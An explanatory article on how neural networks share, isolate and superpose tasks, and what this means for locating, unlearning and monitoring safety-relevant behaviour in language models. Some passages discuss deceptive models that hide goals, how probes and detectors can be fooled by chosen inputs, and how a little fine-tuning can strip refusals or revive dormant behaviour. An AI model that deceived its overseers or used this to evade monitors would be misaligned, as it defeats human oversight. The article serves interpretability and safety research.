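# How tasks share one neural network, and whether sharing hides safety-relevant behaviour

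## Sharing, isolating and superposing tasks in one network

A neural network can learn many tasks with a single set of internal parts. Large language models are the extreme case, where one network translates, adds numbers, writes code and declines to help with a bomb. Some of what a model learns matters for safety. Refusing harmful requests is protective, while a habit of hiding goals, or detailed knowledge of how to culture a pathogen, is dangerous. These behaviours share a network with thousands of ordinary skills, and may well use some of the same parts. The question is whether this sharing makes them harder to find, to remove, or to monitor while the model runs.

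Psychologists and computer scientists studied how tasks share a network long before anyone asked this about language models. Their early results concern different ways of training, so both stand, even though sharing looked like a serious flaw in 1989 and like an easy way to improve learning by 1997.

### Neurons, weights and tasks

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each neuron has an activation, a number that it passes along connections to other neurons. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron's activation raises or lowers the other's. An input, such as the pixels of a picture, sets the activations of the first layer. These activations then pass through one or more hidden layers to an output layer, which gives the answer. Training repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct ones and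 adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Backpropagation, the usual method for calculating these adjustments, traces the error backwards through the layers.

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations change with every input. Thomas and McClelland make the same distinction in *Connectionist models of cognition*, where processing consists of patterns of activation and knowledge is stored in the strengths of the connections.

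A task is a mapping from inputs to outputs that a network or person has learned. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of naming a colour, which maps an object's colour to a spoken word. Under this definition, three properties of an object (colour, shape, texture) and three ways of responding (speaking, typing, pointing) make nine tasks, one for each pairing.

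Multi-task learning means training one network on several tasks, while multitasking means performing two or more tasks at the same time. A network that has learned many tasks may never have performed two of them at once.

### Two tasks and a handful of neurons

In a hypothetical example, a small network sees two squares, one on the left and one on the right, each red, green or blue. Its speech task is to name the colour of the left square, and its key task is to press a key that matches the colour of the right square. An extra input switches each task on or off.

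The network could do both tasks with three hidden neurons, one for each colour. Whichever task is on, the relevant square drives these three neurons, and both outputs read from them. In this shared arrangement, the pattern of activity that serves both tasks is called a shared representation. What the network learns about recognising red in the speech task also helps with the key task.

Under isolation, each of the two tasks has its own three colour neurons. This requires six colour neurons, twice as many as sharing, and training on one task does not improve performance on the other.

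Now suppose the network keeps six separate colour features, three per task, but has only four hidden neurons. Each feature then has to be a pattern of activation across several neurons, which can be described as a direction in a four-dimensional space. Six directions in four dimensions cannot all be at right angles, so some overlap, and when "left red" is active other features seem faintly active too. Storing features in this overlapping way is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary training can produce it. In one experiment, a tiny network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored extra features as overlapping directions. It could tolerate the resulting interference because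 rare features are seldom active at the same time. The paper also showed that, in limited cases, simple circuits such as one that computes an absolute value can run in superposition.

Sharing and superposition look much the same to anyone who inspects single neurons, since either way one neuron serves both tasks. But superposed features have separate directions, and a researcher who finds them can in principle act on one task alone. With a shared red neuron, both tasks use the same piece of information, so deleting it affects both. The most a researcher can do is cut the neuron's connections to one of the outputs, which leaves the information itself in place.

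### Competition over weights

Tasks in one network can harm each other while the network is learning or while it is running, and both kinds of harm are called "interference". During learning, the weight values that suit a new task may ruin performance on an old one.

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen encountered this problem in 1989 with a network that learned to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. They first trained the network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, until it answered all of them correctly, and then on the 17 sums that contain a two. Its score on the ones fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget old material as they learn new material, but usually gradually.

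The network forgets because training on the twos alone moves its weights to values that give the right answers for the twos, and nothing keeps them near values that also give the right answers for the ones. French attributes the forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also lets these networks generalise to new examples. Early remedies mostly reduced forgetting by making the hidden patterns for different items overlap less, which was a step towards isolation, but networks with sparse hidden patterns generalised less well. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that training modern deep networks on something new can still drastically erase what they learned before.

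McCloskey and Cohen judged forgetting by whether the network still gave the right answers. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French also describes, measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. They found that networks which seemed to have lost everything could often recover it very quickly, which shows that something of the old task survived in the weights. Later work found that some forgetting is more complete. This matters a good deal for safety, because a failed test doesn't show whether a network has lost a skill or only stopped showing it.

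Competition over weights is worst when a network learns tasks one after another. French describes a parallel in animal experiments. Rats that had learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8, relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as if they had forgotten the first interval. Rats that had learned both intervals during the same period could later switch between them quickly.

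Rich Caruana, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, trained his networks on all their tasks at the same time and found that sharing helped. One experiment in *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) used a simulated road, seen as a single line of 32 pixels. The main task was to predict the steering direction, and the eight extra tasks included finding the road's edges and estimating the brightness of its surface. A network that learned all nine tasks made steering errors about 16% smaller than the best network trained on steering alone, and 28% smaller than the average one, though all of them had seen the same road images.

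The advantage came from the information in the extra tasks. When Caruana shuffled the answers to those tasks among the training examples, so that they no longer matched the right road, the advantage disappeared. This rules out other explanations, such as the extra outputs adding useful noise. It is fairly clear how the information helps. During training, the error signals from all tasks add up at the hidden layer, so if two tasks both depend on where the road's edge is, the neurons that detect it receive two noisy training signals instead of one. The network can also learn a feature that it probably wouldn't have learned from one task alone, because another task makes that feature easy to learn.

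In a network that predicted what a robot would sense further along its path, joint training cut the error by 11% at eight metres but may have slightly worsened the easy prediction at one metre.

Caruana also found both sharing and isolation in one network, which had 64 hidden neurons and learned 120 small logical tasks of the form "if A is greater than one half, give B, otherwise give C". Tasks with more variables in common shared more hidden neurons, and tasks with none in common tended to use different ones, even though the network was given no information about which tasks were related.

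A network with 64 hidden neurons is far smaller than a language model, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, the parts that produce a refusal should overlap most with those used for skills that need the same information, such as a chemistry tutor's ability to recognise that a question is about explosives.

### Competition over activity

Tasks can interfere with each other while running, even if no weight changes. Suppose both tasks in the two-squares example are on, with red on the left and green on the right. In the shared arrangement, the red and green neurons are both active, each output receives both signals, and nothing marks which colour belongs to which output. If one task is switched off, the other works perfectly again. The isolated arrangement doesn't have this interference. In superposition, the outcome depends on how much the active directions overlap.

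Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, tested this with a network for a simulated drone. The drone had two inputs, a GPS position and a camera image, and two outputs, the location of an object and its type. Each pairing of an input with an output was a task, so there were four. Suppose the network has to locate something from the GPS position while classifying the object in the image. If each input has one encoding shared between its two tasks, its signal reaches both outputs. The two unrequested tasks then run alongside the requested ones and corrupt the answers.

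Ravi and colleagues then set the share of hidden neurons that the tasks had in common at 0%, 50% or 100%. More overlap led to faster learning but more errors when the network ran two tasks together. Some errors remained even at 0%, so shared hidden neurons cannot explain all of them. In another experiment, they varied how often the network had to perform two tasks at once during training, up to 90% of the time. More of this training moved the tasks' internal patterns further apart and slowed learning. Training on one task at a time creates no such pressure to separate the patterns. The same trade-off between learning quickly and performing tasks together may explain why people can talk while walking but cannot do two sums at once.

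Competition over weights could make a language model lose a refusal when someone trains it further, and competition over activity could make the refusal fail while the model is working on something else in the same prompt.

### Locating, removing and monitoring

A behaviour that shares its parts with others may be harder to deal with. Dealing with it can mean any of three operations, and a method can succeed at one and fail at another.

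Locating a behaviour means identifying its circuit, the subset of the network's parts that is causally responsible for it. The basic tool is ablation, in which researchers switch off a part, for example by setting its activation to zero, and see what stops working. A proposed circuit passes the test if switching it off stops the behaviour and switching off other parts does not. A circuit can pass even if another task uses some of the same parts. If the speech and key tasks share three colour neurons, the speech circuit correctly includes all three, even though ablating them also ruins the key task.

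*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes unlearning as removing undesirable knowledge or capabilities from a model while preserving its performance on everything else. The removal has to hold however a request is worded. A circuit's specificity is how much more its removal harms its own task than other tasks, and sharing between tasks should reduce it.

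The experiments on relearning suggest a further test of whether a behaviour has been removed, using fine-tuning, which means training a trained model further on a smaller dataset. If a little fine-tuning brings the behaviour back, the removal was shallow. For a protective behaviour such as refusal, the concern is instead that a little fine-tuning could remove it. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits to what a model already contains, and that further training can easily undo a model's training to refuse.

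Knowing where a language model stores a fact does not necessarily tell you where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) located facts with causal tracing, which corrupts an input and then restores activations place by place to see where the fact comes back. The results did not indicate which layer was best to edit when replacing one fact with another. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that only some ways of locating a fact help with editing. Edits to the parts that turn a fact into an answer were fragile, because a differently worded question could reach the fact by another route and retraining could repair the broken one. Edits where the model first looks up the fact held better. The toy network shows why edits near the output are fragile. Cutting the connections from the red neuron to the speech output silences the word "red", but the neuron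 still detects red, and a short spell of training can reconnect it.

Monitoring has the weakest requirements. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that detects one property from a network's activations. A probe succeeds if it classifies new inputs with few misses and few false alarms, even if it doesn't identify the cause of what it detects. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a signal that cannot distinguish a model that is deceiving from one that merely recognises deception. A monitor using this signal would still catch the deceiving model, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever a model processed something like a spy novel, which would soon frustrate its operators.

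Superposition can therefore prevent a crude ablation from separating two tasks, while a probe still largely works. If each of the six colour features is spread over all four neurons, switching off any one neuron damages both tasks, but a probe that combines all four activations can still detect "left red".

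## Mathematical limits on running several tasks at once

The two-squares network with shared colour neurons fails when both its tasks are on, and separate neurons for each task would solve the problem. A large network has plenty of neurons, but in the models in *Multitasking versus multiplexing* (Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues, 2014), even modest sharing sharply reduced the number of tasks worth running together, and the size of the network made almost no difference. *Multitasking versus multiplexing* proposed that tasks interfere with each other because they use the same representations. This would explain why people can rarely do more than a few demanding things at once, and often only one, although the prefrontal cortex, the brain region most involved in deliberate control, has about three billion neurons.

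Later papers turned this idea into mathematics that applies to artificial networks as well as brains. It concerns multitasking, not multi-task learning.

### Tasks as lines in a graph

The model is a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each kind of input or output is a node, and each task the network has learned is an edge from an input to an output. Naming a colour, for example, is the edge from colour to speaking. A node stands for a whole representation, such as all the neurons that encode colour, so two edges that meet at a node share that representation.

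Two tasks conflict directly if they share an input or an output. With a shared output, two inputs compete to determine one response, so a person can't say "red" and "square" at the same moment. Musslick, Dey and colleagues (2016), in *Controlled vs. Automatic Processing*, also count a shared input as a conflict because the two tasks then process only one independent source of information, even though a person could say a colour and type it at the same time.

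Tasks can also conflict indirectly, when a third learned task runs from the input of one to the output of the other. Feng and colleagues give an example based on the Stroop test, in which people see a word such as GREEN printed in red ink. Suppose someone has to name the ink colour aloud and also press a button that matches the word. These tasks have different inputs (ink and word) and different outputs (voice and hand). But anyone who can read has also learned to read words aloud. The two assigned tasks already activate the input and output of that third task, so it runs too, and "green" competes with "red" as the spoken response.

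In graph theory, a matching is a set of edges that share no nodes. It is an induced matching if no other edge in the graph connects two edges in the set. In the model from *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2017), tasks can run together without interference only if they form an induced matching.

Suppose a network has three inputs (colour, shape, texture) and three outputs (speaking, typing, pointing), and has learned one task per input: colour–speaking, shape–typing and texture–pointing. No two of these tasks share an input or output, and the network has learned no other tasks, so it can do all three at once.

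Now suppose it also learns colour–typing, shape–pointing and texture–speaking. Each input then has two tasks, and the six edges form a ring. Colour–speaking conflicts directly with colour–typing, which has the same input, and with texture–speaking, which has the same output. It conflicts indirectly with shape–typing, because colour–typing links the two, and with texture–pointing, because texture–speaking links them. The network can therefore combine colour–speaking only with shape–pointing. Every other task in the ring can also be combined with only one task, so the network can do at most two at once.

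If the network learns all nine tasks, a third task links any two that have different inputs and outputs, so the network can do only one task at a time.

| Tasks learned | Conflicts per task | Most tasks at once | Pairs that can run together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (one per input) | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 (a ring) | 4 | 2 | 3 of 15 |
| 9 (all) | 8 | 1 | 0 of 36 |

The original three tasks ran together perfectly at first, but every pair of them conflicts in the ring, even though their inputs and outputs have not changed. If trained models behave like this, a test showing that two behaviours work together may stop being valid once the model learns something else.

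### Do trained networks obey the rule?

Musslick and colleagues checked the rule on 100 small networks with six inputs and six outputs. They trained each network on 12 of the 36 possible tasks, one task at a time, and then tested it on two, three or four tasks at once. Errors were much smaller when the graph predicted no conflict, but they weren't zero, which is unsurprising in networks that had never been trained to multitask.

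In *Nature Physics* in 2021, Petri and Musslick reported a larger test, with 400 networks that had each learned between 4 and 30 tasks. For each network, they worked out the largest set of tasks without conflicts. The best accuracy the network could reach dropped as soon as it ran more tasks at once than that set contained. They had fixed some of the weights in advance so that tasks with the same input had to share its representation completely. The main test therefore shows the effect of full sharing, not how much sharing a network would develop by itself. They report that the result also held when they didn't fix those weights.

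The graph treats interference between two tasks as all-or-nothing and mutual. In real networks, including these small trained ones, interference comes in degrees and can be mostly one-way. The predictions were still good, so the simplification seems tolerable at this scale.

### Why a bigger network does not remove the limit

Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, found that the largest conflict-free set of tasks grows in proportion to the network's size. However, only one set of tasks, or very few, reaches that maximum, and the tasks that a situation calls for will seldom be exactly those. Petri and colleagues therefore also calculated how many tasks from a randomly drawn set the network could be expected to perform together. That number grows strongly sub-linearly, so a network twice as large can be expected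 to perform far fewer than twice as many tasks together.

The 2021 paper gives a formula for the chance that a random set of tasks contains no conflict at all. It becomes simple if every task has about the same number of conflicts. Let p be the fraction of all pairs of tasks that conflict, and let k be the number of tasks someone wants to run. A set of k tasks contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and every pair has to be free of conflict, so the chance is roughly

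(1 − p)^(k(k − 1)/2).

If one in five pairs of tasks conflicts, two random tasks can run together 80% of the time, three about 51% and five about 11%. For ten tasks, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. The formula doesn't include the size of the network.

The effect of conflicts between tasks depends on whether one failure makes all the tasks fail. Petri and Musslick give juggling as an example where it does. The expected number of successes is then k times the chance above. If one pair of tasks in five conflicts, this number peaks at 1.6 when the network attempts two tasks and falls to about 0.5 at five. When each task counts separately, as with driving and listening to a conversation, attempting more tasks always helps, but each extra task adds less.

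The formula gives the same answer for every size of network only if p stays the same as the network grows, which means that a network with ten times as many tasks has ten times as many conflicts per task. If the number of conflicts per task stayed the same instead, p would shrink, and any fixed number of tasks would become safer to combine. Petri and Musslick also tried this case and found that capacity depended on size, but only weakly, and that the overall pattern was the same. It isn't obvious which assumption is closer to the truth for a large language model.

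Extra neurons raise the limit on how many tasks a network can run at once only if they give the tasks separate representations. If they only enlarge the shared representations, or let the network learn more tasks that use them, the tasks still conflict.

Alon and colleagues found another reason not to rely on the largest conflict-free set. A network can contain a very large one and also a block in which every input connects to every output, so only one task in the block can run at a time. If the important tasks lie in that block, the large set elsewhere doesn't help. They therefore studied the worst case in a network with n inputs and n outputs, where every input and every output belongs to d tasks. They proved that every such network has a set of n tasks, no two sharing an input or output, of which at most 9n/√d can run together. This limit is below n only when d exceeds 81, and it halves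 each time d quadruples. In networks with more layers, the worst case is even worse, as long as d is much larger than the number of layers.

The arrangement of the edges also matters. Alon and colleagues built sparse, random-looking networks in which at least half the tasks in any sufficiently small set can run together. Petri and Musslick found that a network can run more tasks at once when a few tasks have most of the conflicts than when the conflicts are spread evenly.

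### Why training favours sharing anyway

Although sharing limits how many tasks a network can run at once, networks do so much of it because it speeds up learning. *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures* (Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, 2017) showed this in a simplified network that allows an exact calculation.

Their network has M inputs and M outputs, and it learns one task for each pairing of an input with an output. In the shared arrangement, one set of hidden neurons serves all M tasks that use a given input. As in Caruana's networks, the error signals from these tasks add up at the shared neurons, and the network learns √M times faster than it would learn a single task alone. The gain is smaller than M because the tasks share only the first of two layers of weights, and each task must still learn its own connections from the hidden neurons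 to its output.

This network can do only one task at a time. To let it do more, a designer can divide the outputs into Q groups and give each group its own hidden neurons. The network can then run Q tasks at once, one from each group, but each set of hidden neurons now learns from only M/Q tasks. If t is the number of training steps the network needs, then

t² ∝ Q/M.

With 16 inputs and 16 outputs, a network that can run four tasks at once needs twice as much training as one that can run a single task, and a network that can run all 16 at once needs four times as much.

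The analysis has two limitations. Musslick and colleagues chose by hand which neurons were active for each task, which an ordinary network would have to learn, and the paper gives the formula but not its proof. Their simulations of ordinary networks that learned nine tasks do support the analysis. Some of these networks began training with similar weights for tasks that used the same input, which pushed them towards sharing. When the tasks relied on the same features of the input, these networks learned faster but made more errors running two tasks at once. When the tasks had less in common, the push towards sharing helped learning less but still harmed multitasking.

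Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error, leads to shared representations only because they improve sooner than separate ones. Once they have reduced the error, little is left to drive the growth of separate representations. Ravi and colleagues trained a drone network that showed the same trade-off.

### When an ideal learner should share

Sagiv and colleagues worked out when sharing would still be the best choice for a learner that could weigh all the consequences.

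The learner goes through a series of trials, each requiring n tasks, and earns one point for every task it does correctly. With shared representations, it has to do the tasks one after another, and it loses C points for the second task, 2C for the third, and so on. Separate representations take longer to learn, but they let it do all the tasks at once without losing points.

The two strategies are equally good when C equals

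2 × E[n] × (1 − S/B) / E[n(n − 1)].

Here n is the number of tasks in a trial, E[n] is its average, and E[n(n − 1)] is the average of n(n − 1), which is large when many trials call for several tasks. B is the expected number of successes at any one task over all trials if the learner shares, and S is the corresponding number if it keeps the tasks separate. In both, later successes may count for less than early ones. If the penalty for waiting is below this break-even value, the learner should share.

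One of their environments has 1,000 trials, of which 70% call for one task and 10% each call for two, three and four tasks. The learner reaches 50% accuracy after 200 trials with shared representations and after 400 with separate ones. With mild discounting of future rewards, the break-even value of C is about 0.75, so separate representations are worth learning only if waiting would reduce a task's reward by more than about three quarters.

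The answer depends heavily on how long the learner will use its skills. Without discounting, the formula gives about 0.4 for the same environment, and with 10,000 trials instead of 1,000 it gives about 0.03. Sharing therefore suits a learner that discounts future rewards heavily or has little time, while one that will use its skills for years, often several at once, should accept the slower training that comes with keeping tasks separate.

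Sagiv and colleagues assumed, rather than derived, that shared representations are faster to learn, so their result depends on work such as Musslick and colleagues'. Their learner also chooses deliberately between the strategies, which gradient descent doesn't do. Training on one task at a time creates no pressure to separate the tasks, so a network trained this way could easily end up sharing more than suits its later use.

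### Recurrent networks that select one task

In the models so far, activity passes once from input to output. In a recurrent network, neurons also feed back to one another, so a pattern of activity can sustain itself and change over time. Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026) studied such networks mathematically in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*. They built the weights by adding up many components, one for each task, instead of training the networks. A "task" here is a pattern of activity over time, such as a steady oscillation. Every neuron takes part in every task, but each task's activity has its own few directions, almost at right angles to those of the other tasks.

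The tasks compete even though they overlap so little. In one simulation, the network held an oscillation and a switch that settles into one of two states. Both patterns began to develop, and then the one with the stronger weights took over and the other died away. A neuron's response flattens out as its input grows, so strong activity in one task pushes many neurons towards the flat part of their range. There they respond less to any input, and the weaker task can no longer sustain itself. The effect persists in an infinitely large network. The graph model does not capture this competition, because in that model two tasks can disturb each other only if they share a node or another task links them.

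When the network holds many tasks, the small remaining overlaps between them add up to noise. Past a certain ratio of tasks to neurons, no task dominates and the activity fluctuates irregularly. Each task is still faintly present in these fluctuations, and Marschall and colleagues could detect the oscillation by averaging over many samples. Slightly strengthening one task's component of the weights is then enough to select that task and suppress the others. For 10,000 tasks, each weight needs to change by on the order of a hundredth of its typical size. If trained language models were at all similar, a little fine-tuning could bring out a dormant behaviour without teaching the model anything new.

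There are good reasons to be cautious about that step. The journal *eLife* published the unrevised paper alongside its reviews in September 2026. The editors called the evidence solid, but the reviewers questioned how far it generalises. In this model, only a change to the weights could select a task; a signal fed in along the task's own directions could not. One reviewer pointed out that trained recurrent networks routinely switch tasks in response to their inputs, and that Marschall and colleagues had tried only one of the plausible directions for such a signal. The same reviewer noted that other recurrent networks produce outputs for several tasks at once, and asked whether overlap between tasks, rather than flattening responses, explains why the dominant task collapses when there are many others. Another reviewer objected that the paper calls the irregular activity chaotic without demonstrating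 that it is.

Marschall and colleagues attribute the result that only one task stays active to a simplifying assumption about how the weights are distributed. They suggest that a network with several distinct populations of neurons could keep more than one task active. The claim that tasks compete because neurons' responses flatten therefore seems better supported than the claim that only one task can ever be active at a time.

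### Running tasks together and finding them

These results concern whether a network can perform several tasks at once, not whether one of them can be removed. As in the two-squares network, deleting a shared node harms every task that uses it, while deleting an edge removes only one task. Deleting an edge can even help the other tasks. Without colour–typing, the ring network could do colour–speaking and shape–typing together. In a real network, an ablation may damage both the connections that belong to one task and the representation that several tasks share, and the proofs can't be used to work out how much it damages each.

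These limits also don't directly affect whether an observer can find a task, because the observer can have the network perform it alone, without conflict from other tasks. In the small networks, sharing was easy to detect. Musslick and colleagues recorded the average activity for each task on its own and compared the patterns. If two tasks had strongly correlated patterns in the hidden layer, the researchers inferred that the tasks shared an input representation, and they did the same for the output layer. For one network with 12 tasks, this recovered the exact graph of what it had learned. The method needs only one set of recordings per task, while the number of combinations to test directly grows very rapidly as tasks are added.

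But the method starts from a list of the tasks and a way to make the network perform each one. An observer looking for a habit of hiding goals may have neither.

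## How many circuits fit in the same neurons

The graph model treats every representation as either shared or separate. Superposition is an intermediate case. Each feature (any property of the input that a network represents, such as "left red" or "this text is in French") has its own direction, but the directions overlap. How much one feature interferes with another depends on how many are active at once and how many neurons the layer has.

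A layer can store a very large number of features this way. Running many circuits on the same neurons is much harder, and it is still unclear how much trained networks do it.

### Why the features must rarely be active together

The smallest case that Elhage and colleagues studied has two features and only one neuron to store them in. The network can store one feature as a positive activation and the other as a negative one. It reads them back with two rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. One ReLU reads the stored value directly, and the other reads it with the sign flipped. This works perfectly if only one feature is active. If both are equally active, they cancel out, and the output is the same as if neither were active.

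In their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate when a network makes fewer errors by storing two features in one neuron instead of one. Suppose each feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the other. A network that stores only one feature makes an error whenever the other is active, so it averages p errors per input. A network that stores both makes two errors when both are active and none otherwise, so it averages 2p² errors per input. If p is 1%, storing both features reduces the errors from 100 per 10,000 inputs to 2. If each feature is active more than half the time, storing both causes more errors.

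The ReLU is essential here. Elhage and colleagues show that a linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions. Even the best linear readout of the single neuron captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Most probes are linear, so a poor probe score doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A ReLU readout then recovers a feature's exact value when that feature is the only one active. But if all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so no readout can distinguish this state from one with no active features.

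Elhage and colleagues also found that more common features get more room. Five equally common features formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When one feature was made more common, the other four moved away from it. When it was made rarer, they moved closer, and past a certain point the network stopped storing it. If large models behave similarly, a dangerous behaviour that was rarely needed in training would have a direction closer to its neighbours than an everyday skill would.

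### Neurons that respond to several things

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things isn't necessarily evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of a two-neuron layer that stores one feature in each neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement.

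Their definition of superposition therefore concerns directions, not neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single readout must still recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. Neurons that respond to several features also occur in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own, because random starting weights can place two features on one neuron by chance and training may leave them there.

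In the rotated layer, a researcher who finds the two directions can delete one feature and leave the other intact, but in superposition, deleting a feature's direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it.

### How much noise a detector must tolerate

Two random directions in a layer with D neurons typically overlap by about 1/√D, which is about 0.03 in a layer of 1,000 neurons. If each direction is represented by an arrow of length 1, the overlap is the length of one arrow's shadow on the other. The squares of an arrow's D coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/D and a coordinate's typical size is about 1/√D. The shadow's length is the size of one such coordinate, measured along the other arrow.

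Now suppose a detector measures how far the layer's activity points along one feature's direction. If that feature is active at strength 1, it contributes 1 to the reading. Each other active feature adds or subtracts about 1/√D. These contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so it is their squares that add up. With k other active features, the mean square of the noise is k/D, and its typical size is

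√(k/D).

A natural threshold for the detector is 0.5, halfway between absent and present. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a layer of 1,000 neurons gives these results:

| Other active features | Typical noise | False alarms when the feature is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 50 | 0.22 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 5.7% |
| 250 | 0.50 | 16% |

The detector is as likely to miss a feature that is present as to report one that is absent, because noise is as likely to lower the reading as to raise it. These rates don't depend on the total number of stored features, but someone who runs a detector for every feature will get more false detections as that number grows. If a layer stores 10,000 features and 50 are active, about 49 detectors fire correctly and about 126 fire by mistake.

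A cleverer arrangement of the directions hardly helps. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit on this kind of noise for any F directions in D dimensions and any linear readout. If a feature's own contribution counts as 1, the mean squared contribution of each other feature is at least

(F − D) / (D(F − 1)).

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this limit is a typical contribution of 0.030, compared with 0.032 for the simple detector above. With the best linear readout, random directions almost reach the limit. Directions from trained models, which Borobia and colleagues also measured, did slightly worse than random ones. Because the limit is above zero, a feature's strength cannot be read exactly for every input, but a detector that only distinguishes present from absent can still be right every time if the noise stays below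 the threshold.

The table describes random combinations of features. If k features push the reading in the same direction, their contributions add up to k/√D, which reaches 0.5 with only 16 features in a layer of 1,000 neurons. Shi and colleagues report a proof that a single linear readout that works for every combination of k features needs a number of neurons nearly proportional to k². A readout that searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activity needs a number roughly proportional to k. A linear detector that is very accurate on average could therefore still fail against an attacker who chooses the inputs.

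Overlap also determines how much a deletion damages other features. Removing one direction from a layer of 1,000 neurons takes away, on average, a thousandth of the squared strength of every other feature, which hardly matters, but removing a behaviour that uses 100 random directions takes away about a tenth.

### From storing features to computing with them

If the tolerable noise is fixed and few features are active at once, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. The number of outputs it can compute grows much more slowly. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute the logical AND of many pairs of features, where each output is on only when both features in its pair are on. Storing m such outputs takes a number of neurons proportional to log m, but the network they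 designed to compute them without error uses about √m × log m neurons. They proved that no general design with a fixed number of layers can do much better.

Specifying which pair each of the m outputs belongs to takes about m log m bits, which the network has to store in its weights. A layer with D neurons has only about D² weights, so m cannot grow much faster than D². The proof applies to a design that must handle any list of pairs, so a network built for one particular list, especially a regular one, may need fewer neurons.

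The same principle applies to whole circuits. Suppose we want to fit T small networks, each with d neurons per layer, into one large network with D neurons per layer. If each small network has its own neurons, only D/d of them fit.

To fit more small networks, the designer copies each small neuron onto several large ones and reads its value as the average of the copies. Each large neuron then serves many small networks. The designer arranges the copies so that neurons from two different small networks share at most one large neuron. If one network interferes with another, it therefore corrupts only one of the several copies.

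Some signal from the active small networks still spills into inactive ones. In the next layer, the inactive networks' weights carry it back to the active networks as noise. Those weights are present even when a network is unused, so the noise grows with the total number of small networks, not just the number in use.

The first version of this calculation, from 2024, got the build-up of noise over several layers wrong. In a deep network with that design, the noise would have overwhelmed the signal. When T small networks of width d share a large network of width D, each layer multiplies the noise by about √(Td/D) if nothing suppresses it. For 1,000 small networks of width 10 in a large network of width 1,000, the noise more than triples at each layer.

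A correction in 2025 changed the design so that a large neuron stays silent unless an active small network is using it. Most of the paths through which noise could spread are then closed. If k small networks are active, the mean squared noise in an active one, relative to its signal, is roughly

(l − 1) × k × T × d²/D²

after l layers. It now grows steadily with depth instead of multiplying. The formula leaves out constant factors, and it holds only while the noise is too weak to switch on neurons that should be silent.

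The main conclusion of the original calculation survived. A small network has about d² weights per layer and the large one has D², so the number of small networks that fit depends on the ratio of their weights, not their neurons. For D = 1,000 and d = 10, the calculation gives these upper limits:

| Arrangement | Small networks that fit |
|---|---|
| Separate neurons for each | 100 |
| Superposed, one active at a time | 10,000 |
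| Superposed, ten active, judged by average noise | 1,000 |
| Superposed, ten active, judged by the worst case | 100 |

The superposed figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors. At roughly these counts, the noise becomes as large as the signal, so a usable network would hold fewer small networks. In the last row, where ten small networks can be active at once and none is ever allowed to fail, superposition fits no more of them than isolation does.

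### A test with hand-written weights

Researchers tested the corrected design by writing the weights of such a network by hand. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer, and each small network inside it was four neurons wide. Each small network was designed to rotate a two-dimensional arrow by its own fixed angle in each layer, as long as an on-off signal was on. The researchers fit 557 small networks into the large one, compared with the 250 that would have fit without sharing neurons.

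The network worked for only a few layers. With one small network active, the average result was better than a guess after four of the five rotations, but all 557 small networks beat a guess only for the first two. With two active, all of them beat a guess only for the first rotation. With three active, at least one failed to beat a guess even for the first rotation.

The noise grew faster than the calculation predicted. Once it was strong enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons. The network had no layers set aside for cleaning up errors. Such layers might have delayed the collapse.

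The design worked as intended while T × (d/D)² was below about 0.004. For a network of this size, that allows about 250 small networks, the same number that would fit without superposition. If the same threshold held for other sizes, superposition would fit more small networks than keeping them separate only when the large network was more than 250 times as wide as each small one. To fit ten times as many, it would have to be 2,500 times as wide. In the example with D = 1,000 and d = 10, only 40 small networks would work reliably, fewer than the 100 that fit separately.

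The threshold comes from one kind of circuit, so it is a rough guide at best. Large language models have layers tens of thousands of neurons wide, which may be enough for narrow circuits to benefit from superposition. Even so, a model does not seem able to run an almost unlimited number of independent circuits in superposition. The common belief that it can comes from confusing the number of features a layer can store with the number of circuits it can run.

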